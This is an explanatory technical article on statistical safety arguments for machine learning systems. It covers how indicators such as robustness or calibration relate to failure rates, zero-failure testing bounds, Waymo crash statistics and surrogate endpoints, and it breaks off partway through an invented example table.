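# Measurable correlates of safety failures as evidence in statistical safety arguments for AI

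## What is a statistical safety argument, and where do correlations enter it?

A statistical safety argument uses measurements on a sample to support a claim about how often a system will fail in use. Engineers rely on such arguments when they cannot prove that a system is safe, which is usually the case with machine learning. The argument is normally part of an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case supports its main safety claim with narrower claims, supports those with test results and analyses, and states the assumptions.

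According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Aviation, rail and medicine later adopted it. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, which *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and a public authority or designated assessor reviews the claims, arguments and evidence, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), published shortly before the vote.

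The pedestrian detector in such a car can serve as an example throughout. It takes images from a camera and draws a box around each person it finds, and the rest of the car uses those boxes to decide whether to brake.

### Requirements without a full specification

For ordinary software, an engineer can often specify what the program must output for each kind of input and check the code against that specification. Nobody can do this for the pedestrian detector, because a single high-definition video frame consists of more than six million numbers and no known rule over those numbers separates people from everything else. Developers therefore use machine learning, where a data set takes the place of the detailed specification (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). No data set can contain every scene that a camera on the open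 road might record.

Engineers can write down a set of constraints. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) derives one for a car's pedestrian detector. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. For the learned model, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws around a pedestrian be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. Someone still has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how much of a person a parked van may hide before a miss no longer counts as an error, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

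Simon Burton, then at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, gave the problem a formal shape. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, separates assumptions from guarantees. The assumptions A describe the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The guarantees G are what the output must satisfy whenever the assumptions hold. Ideally every input *i* that meets the assumptions would produce an output that meets the guarantees. Since nobody can establish that for a realistic detector, Burton settles for a probability:

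$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \;\ge\; AC$$

Here M(i) is the system's output for input *i*, and P(i) is the probability that the input occurs in use. The fraction is the chance that the system meets its guarantee, given that the assumptions hold. AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest success rate that counts as acceptably safe. Hawkins and colleagues write that this criterion can come from the performance of an existing system, a published standard, or the views of experts and users. The UN rules use the first of these sources, with the human driver as the existing system.

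The overall failure rate depends heavily on the weights P(i). In an invented example, a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day, 1% on dry nights and 10% on rainy nights, and these conditions make up 80%, 18% and 2% of its encounters with people. Its overall failure rate is 0.46%, so it passes a criterion of 99.5% success. In a wetter city, where rainy nights account for 5% of encounters and daytime for 77%, the same detector's failure rate rises to about 0.76% and it no longer passes. A test set with equal numbers of images from each condition would give a failure rate of 3.7%.

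Burton concedes that nobody can know P exactly for something as complex as driving. Engineers instead count failures in a sample and use the measured failure rate λ to estimate P, which treats every sampled input as equally likely. The estimate is only as good as the match between the sample and the operational profile, which is how often each situation really occurs. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operating domain into situations and estimate reliability separately for each. They then weight these estimates by beliefs about how often each situation arises and combine them using Subjective Logic, a calculus that represents uncertainty as well as belief. When they applied this method to a detector of people and other road users, they found local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden.

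### From cause to safety failure

Burton's causal model extends an older one from dependability engineering, in which a fault leads to an error and an error to a failure. Suppose the training images contain few people carrying umbrellas at night. This causes a weakness in the detector, which never learns to recognise such people reliably. Burton calls the weakness an insufficiency, and on most drives it makes no difference. When someone with an umbrella steps off a dark kerb, the input triggers the weakness and the detector draws no box, which is an error. Whether a safety failure follows depends on the rest of the system. Later software might track the person from earlier images, or a radar might report an obstacle. If nothing compensates and the car takes an unsafe action, the system has failed in the sense relevant to the assurance case.

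The distinction between an error and a safety failure matters because one detector can be much more dangerous than another with the same average miss rate. Later software can filter out isolated misses fairly easily, but ten misses in a row, at 50 kilometres an hour and 20 images a second, mean that the car travels about seven metres without registering the person. Burton therefore thinks the usual summary accuracy scores are of limited use here.

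The model yields four categories of evidence:

- **Direct measurement.** Engineers run the whole system on a sample of inputs and count the failures. The lower the failure rate they have to demonstrate, the more exact the estimate must be.
- **Properties of the model.** These include how errors spread over the inputs, how the detector copes with known difficult conditions, and its robustness, or how much one can disturb an image before the output becomes wrong. Burton also counts techniques for looking inside the model, such as maps of the image regions that influenced a detection, but warns that these may not measure anything that leads to errors.
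- **Measures during operation.** Examples are a monitor that flags unfamiliar images, a check that a detected person moves at a plausible speed, and a comparison with radar. The relevant figure is the share of dangerous errors that each measure catches.
- **Measures during design.** Developers can collect more balanced training data, change the architecture, or restrict the car to certain roads and weather. They then go back and measure again to find out whether the change helped.

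### The inductive step

Burton does not expect direct measurement to carry an assurance case by itself. The case therefore has to draw on several properties together, and Burton writes the inference like this (slightly simplified):

$$(E_1 \ge VT_1)\;\wedge\;\dots\;\wedge\;(E_n \ge VT_n)\;\;\Rightarrow_{ind}\;\; 1-\lambda \ge AC$$

Each E is a result measured on some sample, and each VT is the validation target that the result must reach. If all the results reach their targets, we infer that the failure rate is low enough. A longer version adds the share of errors in each class that measures during operation must catch. The subscript on the arrow stands for "inductive", meaning that the left side is supposed to make the right side credible but doesn't logically guarantee it. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible.

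Suppose a pedestrian detector keeps 95% of its detections when engineers add sensor noise, its confidence scores are well calibrated (about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 are right), and its test images cover 90% of the listed combinations of weather, light and road type. Even if each of these results meets its target, none of them gives the rate of missed pedestrians. If most misses in use involve people half hidden behind parked cars, the noise result could rise to 100% without changing the failure rate.

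So the arrow needs its own support. Engineers need evidence that detectors scoring better on these properties miss fewer people, and some idea of how many fewer. Otherwise they have no more reason to choose a target of 95% than one of 85% or 99%. Burton likewise requires the argument to show a clear correlation between the properties under investigation and the remaining safety failures. The formula also has no term for overlap between properties. If calibration and robustness to noise both improve when developers add training data, meeting both targets is weaker evidence than two independent successes.

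Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, write that the measured properties are only "hypothesized to be related" to the model's ability to meet its guarantees. They borrow the term *asserted inference* for the claim that the evidence, if sound, supports the conclusion. In their example, a pedestrian recogniser has a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. Tests might show that the monitor detects these inputs reliably without showing whether they account for many of the system's failures. Burton and Herd recommend targeted experiments to find out the extent to which unfamiliar inputs produce wrong outputs and how likely such inputs are in the operating environment. Such an experiment would measure a link, the statistical relation between an indicator (here, the unfamiliarity of an image) and safety failures.

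### Burton's proposal

The 2022 paper closes with a research agenda. The first item is that assuring machine learning will require statistical arguments about the remaining failure rate. In the second, Burton argues that to support the validity of those arguments, researchers need to understand how the underlying causes of insufficiencies lead to errors and then to failures. They should identify these causal relations through both qualitative engineering judgement and "empirically investigated statistical correlations" between measurable properties of the inputs, the models and the safety evidence.

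Correlations have a fairly modest role here. They complement judgement about causes, and Burton nowhere suggests that a strong correlation could replace that judgement or establish safety by itself. The third item also requires anyone who presents a new safety method to show that it measures the property it is supposed to measure and that it reduces the overall rate of safety failures. Burton's paper presents a framework and shows neither. Its table for the pedestrian detector matches insufficiencies with suitable metrics but gives no figures for how strongly any of those metrics correlates with missed pedestrians.

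*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why statistical safety arguments still need judgement about causes. In its constructed model of a camera-based detector, bright scenes correlate with better detection, but only because the weather affects both brightness and detection. An engineer who relied on the correlation and brightened every image would raise the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting images towards medium brightness, which the causal analysis favours, lowers it to 5.39%. The differences are small and the numbers are not from a real car, but the correlation gives the wrong sign for the effect of brightening, and more data of the same kind would not correct it.

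### What a correlation coefficient measures

A correlation coefficient expresses in one number, between −1 and 1, how closely two quantities move together. At 1 they rise together perfectly, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and at 0 the coefficient finds no such pattern. Here are invented results for a detector on five groups of images, sorted by how much of the pedestrian is hidden:

| Share of the person hidden | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
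|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed | 1% | 2% | 3% | 6% | 38% |

Linear correlation (Pearson's coefficient) measures how well a straight line fits the points. For each group, we multiply the two values' differences from their averages. The coefficient is the sum of these products, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Here it is 0.78 rather than 1 because the jump in the last group takes the points off a straight line. Rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) applies the same calculation to the values' ranks, first to fifth. It is exactly 1 here because the miss rate rises at every step.

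Which coefficient is more useful depends on the purpose. To sort images from safest to most dangerous, the order is enough. An assurance case usually needs more than either coefficient, because its acceptance criterion concerns the failure rate, which neither one measures. If a better detector missed a tenth as many people in every group, with miss rates from 0.1% to 3.8%, the failure rate would be ten times lower but both coefficients would stay the same.

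The meaning of a link also depends on what each data point represents. In the table, each point is a group of inputs, so the link holds *across inputs*. It indicates which situations are dangerous for this detector, which helps in designing a monitor or restricting where the car may drive. For a link *across models*, each point is a different detector, and the question is whether detectors that score better on some property have lower failure rates. Burton's inductive step relies most directly on this kind of link, because it infers a model's failure rate from that model's measured properties. For a link *across tests*, each point is a set of tests, and the question might be whether test sets that cover more of the operating domain also uncover more failures. The three kinds correspond roughly to the inputs, models and safety evidence in Burton's proposal.

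A link at one level need not hold at another. Imagine three detectors, each with a monitor that flags unfamiliar images:

| Detector | Images flagged | Missed when flagged | Missed when not flagged | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| B | 30% | 8% | 2% | 3.8% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 4% | 5.1% |

For every detector, misses are roughly four to six times as common on flagged images as on unflagged ones. But a buyer who took few flags as a sign of a safe detector would choose C, which misses the most people. Evidence that an indicator predicts which inputs a model will fail on therefore does not justify using it to compare models.

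### Language models

Burton wrote with supervised learning in mind, where a model learns from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues excluded large language models. Others have since applied safety cases to large language models. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. In a statistical safety argument for a chatbot, the inputs are whatever people type, the operational profile is the mix of requests it receives, and a safety failure might be giving usable instructions for building a weapon. The indicators include scores on safety benchmarks, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

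The inductive step from evidence to a safety claim is no easier here. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticise one published framework for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect the two. They also object to calling a model safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at deployment. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is one step among many. A benchmark score can still be useful evidence, but using it to support a claim about failure rates requires showing that models with higher refusal scores give fewer harmful answers to the requests they actually receive.

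## Why not just measure how often the system fails?

Counting safety failures on a representative sample of inputs doesn't require an indicator, so it doesn't require evidence that an indicator tracks failures. The count also includes failures whose causes nobody anticipated, because a missed pedestrian counts as a failure whatever made the detector miss them.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a component that recognises stop signs. It must miss fewer than 0.2% of them, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. If they test it on 100,000 representative images of stop signs, it has to miss fewer than 149. The threshold is below 200 because a component with a true miss rate of 0.2% would miss 200 on average but could miss fewer by chance.

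### How many trials it takes

The best possible test result is no failures at all. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can reject a failure rate with 95% confidence once it would make such a clean run less than 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

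The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is therefore about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000.

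A system also has to be much better than its target to pass reliably. One that fails on average once in 20,000 trials is twice as good as required here, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

### Rates too low to test

Running 30,000 trials is feasible when the failures are errors on single images. But the most often quoted requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot show that a system meets this requirement.

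Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what we should expect after a test without failures. For an observer with no prior knowledge, *t* hours without a failure give even odds of another *t* hours without one. That observer would therefore need a billion failure-free hours of testing to have even odds of a billion more. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand essentially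 has to believe before the test that the system can run for a million.

Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed one command-and-control system in which, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate.

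Computing has since become much cheaper, so engineers can simulate far more operation than they could in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this, but point out that it leaves doubt about the simulation and about the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. They also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. The lowest failure rate one can support depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

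### What driverless cars have shown

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

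Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now covered almost that distance: 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
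| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. That gap is far too large to be chance. The human figure for injuries includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, by a rough calculation, the reduction would still be about 74%.

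An independent study of an earlier period also found fewer crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, very close to Waymo's own figure.

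There is now good direct evidence, then, that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes and fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Several neighbouring claims lack that support:

- **Deaths.** Waymo's comparison counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries. Even 271 million miles without a single death would only put the upper bound at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate in the RAND calculation.
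- **Individual cities.** Waymo reports no serious crashes in Atlanta, but it has driven only 8.6 million miles there. The benchmark predicts about two, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, which AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* puts down partly to the small sample.
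- **Freeways.** The human benchmark excludes them.

Relying on counting alone also creates a timing problem. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the bound requires about 14 million miles without a serious crash. A company can collect those miles most easily by putting the cars on the road, but the evidence was supposed to inform the decision to put them there. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation and says it judges readiness through its safety case.

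### Starting from what is already known

Bayesian inference can reduce the amount of testing needed by combining test results with prior knowledge. Ordinarily this requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. No engineer really has one, and a distribution chosen for convenience can determine the conclusion.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed, asks for much less. In one version, the assessor states a single prior belief: with confidence θ, the failure rate is no higher than some very good value ε. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. That distribution places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the target rate *p*, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence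 that the system meets its target is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the target is again 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than ε needs about 8,300 trials without a failure to reach 95% confidence in the target, rather than 30,000. An assessor who starts out 75% sure needs about 20,500, and one who starts out 50% sure needs about 32,700, which is no saving.

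The method therefore saves a lot of testing only for someone who already has good reason to think the system is much better than it needs to be. One possible reason is the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, an observer who knows nothing else should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. But this calculation treats the projects as alike and assumes that someone has established that the earlier systems met their targets. Littlewood and Strigini find that evidence of this rarely exists.

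### Building up the rate from small regions

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose another source of prior knowledge in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They note that in their earlier Bayesian work they showed how to combine knowledge about a system's components with road tests, but did not discuss where to get that knowledge. Their newer model calculates a failure rate for an image classifier or similar component from the operational profile and local robustness.

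The model divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell *i*, it estimates the probability Opᵢ that an input in use will fall there, and the share λᵢ of inputs in the cell that the classifier gets wrong. The overall failure rate is the weighted sum

$$\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

Dong and colleagues estimate Opᵢ by fitting a smooth density to operational data, and λᵢ by sampling inputs within the cell and checking the classifier's answers. All inputs in a cell must have the same correct answer, so they keep the cell size below the smallest distance between two data points with different labels.

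In a two-dimensional example with 62,500 cells, the average cell had an error rate of 0.30%. Weighting by the operational profile raised the estimate to 0.49%, because the errors clustered in a region where inputs were common. Images produce too many cells to handle, so the method first compresses each image to a few numbers (8 or 16 in the benchmark experiments). It then estimates the profile and tests only a sample of cells.

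This puts robustness directly into the calculation, so nobody has to show separately that robust classifiers fail less often. Training on deliberately disturbed images can make a detector more robust, but in a case study with a wheeled robot it also cut average precision on traffic signs from 0.98 to about 0.81. An assessment based on robustness alone would have favored the change, though Dong and colleagues warn that such a trade-off can make the system less reliable overall.

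The method relies on seven assumptions, some of them strong. Where a cell contains no data, the method takes the correct answer from a vote among the classifier's own predictions, so it treats consistent errors there as correct. In the two-dimensional example, the calculated upper bound of 0.49% is well below the 1.8% error measured on an ordinary test set. Anyone using the lower figure in an assurance case would have to explain why it is more trustworthy than the measured one.

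### Three assumptions behind the count

Both the simple bound and its Bayesian refinement assume that the trials are independent and representative of real use, and that the system doesn't change afterwards.

A test without failures bounds the failure rate only for the mix of situations tested, which may differ from the mix in use. Kläs and colleagues also consider systems that leave their operating domain, as when a car tested on German roads crosses into France. Since nobody can test representatively for everything outside the domain, they count every such input as a failure. If 0.05% of inputs fall outside, the stop-sign component must achieve a miss rate of 0.15% in testing to meet a target of 0.2%. If 0.2% fall outside, no test result can meet the target.

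Consecutive images may not be independent trials. At 20 images a second, 30,000 of them cover 25 minutes of driving and may show the same few pedestrians repeatedly. The standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per drive and ρ is the correlation between results within a drive. With 300 drives of 100 images each and a modest ρ of 0.1, 30,000 images count as about 2,750 independent ones, and a test with no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 900.

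In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly sampled language models' answers to about 90 safety prompts. Models with similar scores on a few answers per prompt could have substantially different failure rates over many answers. The analysis treats each answer as an independent trial, and Broadwater acknowledges that it would understate the uncertainty if answers were correlated. Repeating the same prompts also doesn't show how a model responds to other prompts.

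*The bound assumes an unchanged system.* Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the damage this could do has no upper limit. High confidence in the repaired program therefore requires another long run without failures. Driverless cars change constantly. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was preparing to drive without human specialists in four more cities, moving its sixth-generation driving system to a new car model, and planning fully autonomous tests on freeways in Dallas. The 271 million miles are relevant to these changes, but the bound does not automatically apply after them.

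### Could indicators fill the gap?

Indicators are attractive because developers can measure them quickly. A team with a new software version cannot wait for millions of miles of driving data, but it can measure robustness, calibration or test coverage before release. If these properties correlate with safety failures, they could help justify the prior confidence θ, or help argue that evidence about the old version still applies to the new one.

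In 1993, Butler and Finelli objected to models that calculate an untestably low failure rate from measurable quantities, and their objection applies here with little change. Such a model needs a function that connects those quantities to the failure rate, and experiments can establish that function only for systems that fail often enough to observe. Checking that the same function holds for extremely reliable systems would take more testing than measuring one such system's failure rate directly.

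Butler and Finelli's example is a computer that runs several separately written programs and takes a vote. If three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure is once in ten million hours, this calculated rate is about 300 times too low, but a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failures. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, which Butler and Finelli discuss, found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

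*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standards document that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini argue that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough to show that a system meets ultra-high reliability requirements. In their 2011 article, they say society can decline to deploy such a system, deploy it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less demanding requirement at first.

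This objection is strongest for failure rates too low to observe. Many acceptance criteria for machine learning are much less strict, such as one missed stop sign in 500. At that level, researchers can compare an indicator with counted failures across many systems. Developers can then use the indicator to run fewer trials, but still enough to notice if it is wrong. If the indicator has been checked only on detectors that miss one pedestrian in a hundred, it would be weak support for a claim that a detector misses only one in ten million.

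## What data would show that an indicator tracks safety failures?

Suppose a team wants to know whether detectors that cope well with sensor noise also miss fewer pedestrians. It could list noise scores and miss rates side by side and calculate a correlation, but the result would be worth little without knowing where the numbers came from. A useful data set has to contain:

- a value of the indicator that the team fixed before it knew the outcome
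- labels for safety failures that do not depend on the indicator
- the conditions of every trial, including the trials where nothing went wrong
- enough failures, which is not the same as enough trials

Timing matters because an indicator calculated after the outcomes are known can be influenced by them. If the team tries ten noise levels and keeps the one that best separates good detectors from bad, the score partly reflects the misses it is supposed to predict. Other quantities exist only once a failure is under way. Emergency braking, for example, may accompany late detections, but it cannot help anyone decide whether to release the detector. Assessors using PROBAST+AI, a checklist for judging medical prediction models, look at whether each predictor is available at the time of intended use, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*.

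Shared labelling errors can distort the measured link between an indicator and safety failures, or create a false one. If annotators start from boxes proposed by a detector similar to the one being tested, they will tend to miss the people that both detectors miss. The same problem arises when one language model grades another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that such judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

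The distortion can even reverse a result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) compares two versions of a product. If the judge recognises 90% of the good answers from the old version but only 87% of those from the new one, a real improvement of 2 percentage points can look like a decline of a quarter of a point. Adding test questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. Human labels for a sample of answers from both versions would reveal it.

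The conditions to record include weather, light, location and software version. For a detector, they also include what the rest of the car did, because an error that the radar corrected is not a safety failure.

### Enough failures

Suppose the team wants to know whether a detector fails twice as often in one kind of scene as in another. The usual approximation for the number of inputs it needs in each group is

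$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, the team needs about 235,000 inputs per group. To tell 1 in 100 from 2 in 100, it needs only about 2,300.

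Both studies would produce about 70 failures in total. For rare failures, the number required depends on the ratio between the two rates, and the rates themselves determine how many inputs it takes to find that many:

| Ratio between the failure rates | Failures needed in total | Inputs per group, if the lower rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 235,000 |
| 1.5 | 196 | 785,000 |
| 1.2 | 950 | 4.3 million |

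These figures assume independent inputs. With the clustering assumed earlier for drives of 100 images, 235,000 images per group becomes about 2.6 million.

Medical statisticians also measure sample size in events rather than patients. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on resampled patient data and concluded that checking such a model on new patients takes at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, prefers a calculation for the particular model and setting to any rule of thumb. Still, a claim to have validated an indicator on a dozen failures should arouse suspicion, however many inputs the study tested.

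### Enough models

For a link across models, each model supplies a single data point, however many inputs the team tested it on. Suppose the correlation between an indicator and the failure rate is 0.5 across 13 models. The standard way to find its uncertainty is Fisher's transformation:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here z is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.316, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.07 to 1.17. This corresponds to correlations from roughly −0.07 to 0.82, so the data from the 13 models are compatible with both no link and a strong one. The team would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

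Even this calculation assumes that the models are independent, and models from the same family aren't. Four versions of a language model that share a base model and most of their training data will tend to have similar indicator values and failure rates. They form a cluster on a scatter plot, so a plot of several families mostly shows how the families differ from each other.

A rough correction, like the one for images from one drive, divides the number of models by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρₓρᵧ, where *m* is the number of models per family, and ρₓ and ρᵧ measure how alike family members are on the indicator and on the failure rate. With 24 models in six families of four, and both similarities at 0.9, the 24 models count as about seven independent models. For an observed correlation of 0.5, this widens the interval from 0.12 to 0.75, which assumes all 24 models are independent, to about −0.41 to 0.91.

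Grouping models by company may not fully account for the dependence between them. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the votes of five models carried about as much information as 1.6 independent votes. These figures describe shared mistakes on individual items, so they can't be used directly in the correction above, but they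 are a reason not to count every model on a leaderboard as independent evidence.

The choice of models can also change the sign of a correlation. According to *BenchScope* (2026), scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark correlate at −0.64 among 188 of the models on one leaderboard and at +0.50 among all 4,576. A reader therefore needs to know how the researchers selected their models, as well as how many they used.

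### How noise hides a link

Measurement error usually makes a link look weaker than it is. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation between models that reflects real differences and would reappear if someone measured again. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

where ρ_X and ρ_Y are now the reliabilities of the indicator and of the measured failure rate.

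Measured failure rates are often less reliable than the indicator. Suppose a group of detectors has true failure rates that average 1 in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in 1,000. Testing each detector on 10,000 inputs yields ten failures on average. Real differences between detectors give this count a variance of 9, and chance adds another 10, so real differences account for 9/19 of the variance, a reliability of 0.47. Even a perfect indicator would then have a correlation of only 0.69 with the measured failure rates. With 100,000 inputs per detector, the reliability rises to 0.90 and the correlation to 0.95.

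Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities can give a badly wrong estimate of the true correlation. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) took two scores for how difficult an image is to learn, each averaged over two training runs, and corrected the correlation between them within each of 100 classes of images. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 or below -1, which is impossible. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can make the result very large. Li and Ni propose correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then using the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the division.

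The formula also fails when the errors in the two measurements are correlated. In the same experiment, the errors of two scores from a single training run had a correlation of 0.28, which inflates the observed correlation between the scores. A team comparing detectors can avoid some of this inflation by measuring robustness on one set of images and counting misses on another.

### What medicine learned about surrogates

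Medical researchers have studied a very similar problem for decades. In one group of breast cancer patients, it took about 13 years for 20% to die but only about six for 20% to die or relapse. A trial that could use relapse in place of death would finish much sooner. Relapse would then be a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) draws on this work for language models in medicine, and Schultzberg applies it to changes in software. For the pedestrian detector, the terms translate like this:

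| Drug trial | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A change to the detector, such as retraining it on noisy images |
| Patient | One encounter with a pedestrian |
| Surrogate endpoint | Whether the detection survives added noise |
| Final outcome | Whether the detector misses the person |
| Trial | A comparison of the old and new versions |

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition of a surrogate in 1989. Its central requirement is that the surrogate capture the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). A study of multiple sclerosis, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, turns Prentice's criteria into four checks: the treatment must improve the final outcome, it must improve the surrogate, the surrogate and the final outcome must correlate,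 and the treatment must have no significant effect on the final outcome once the analysis adjusts for the surrogate.

In the following invented example, two updates improve the noise test equally:

| Version | Detections that survive noise | Missed if they survive | Missed if they don't | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Update A | 80% | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Update B | 80% | 2.5% | 17.5% | 5.5% |

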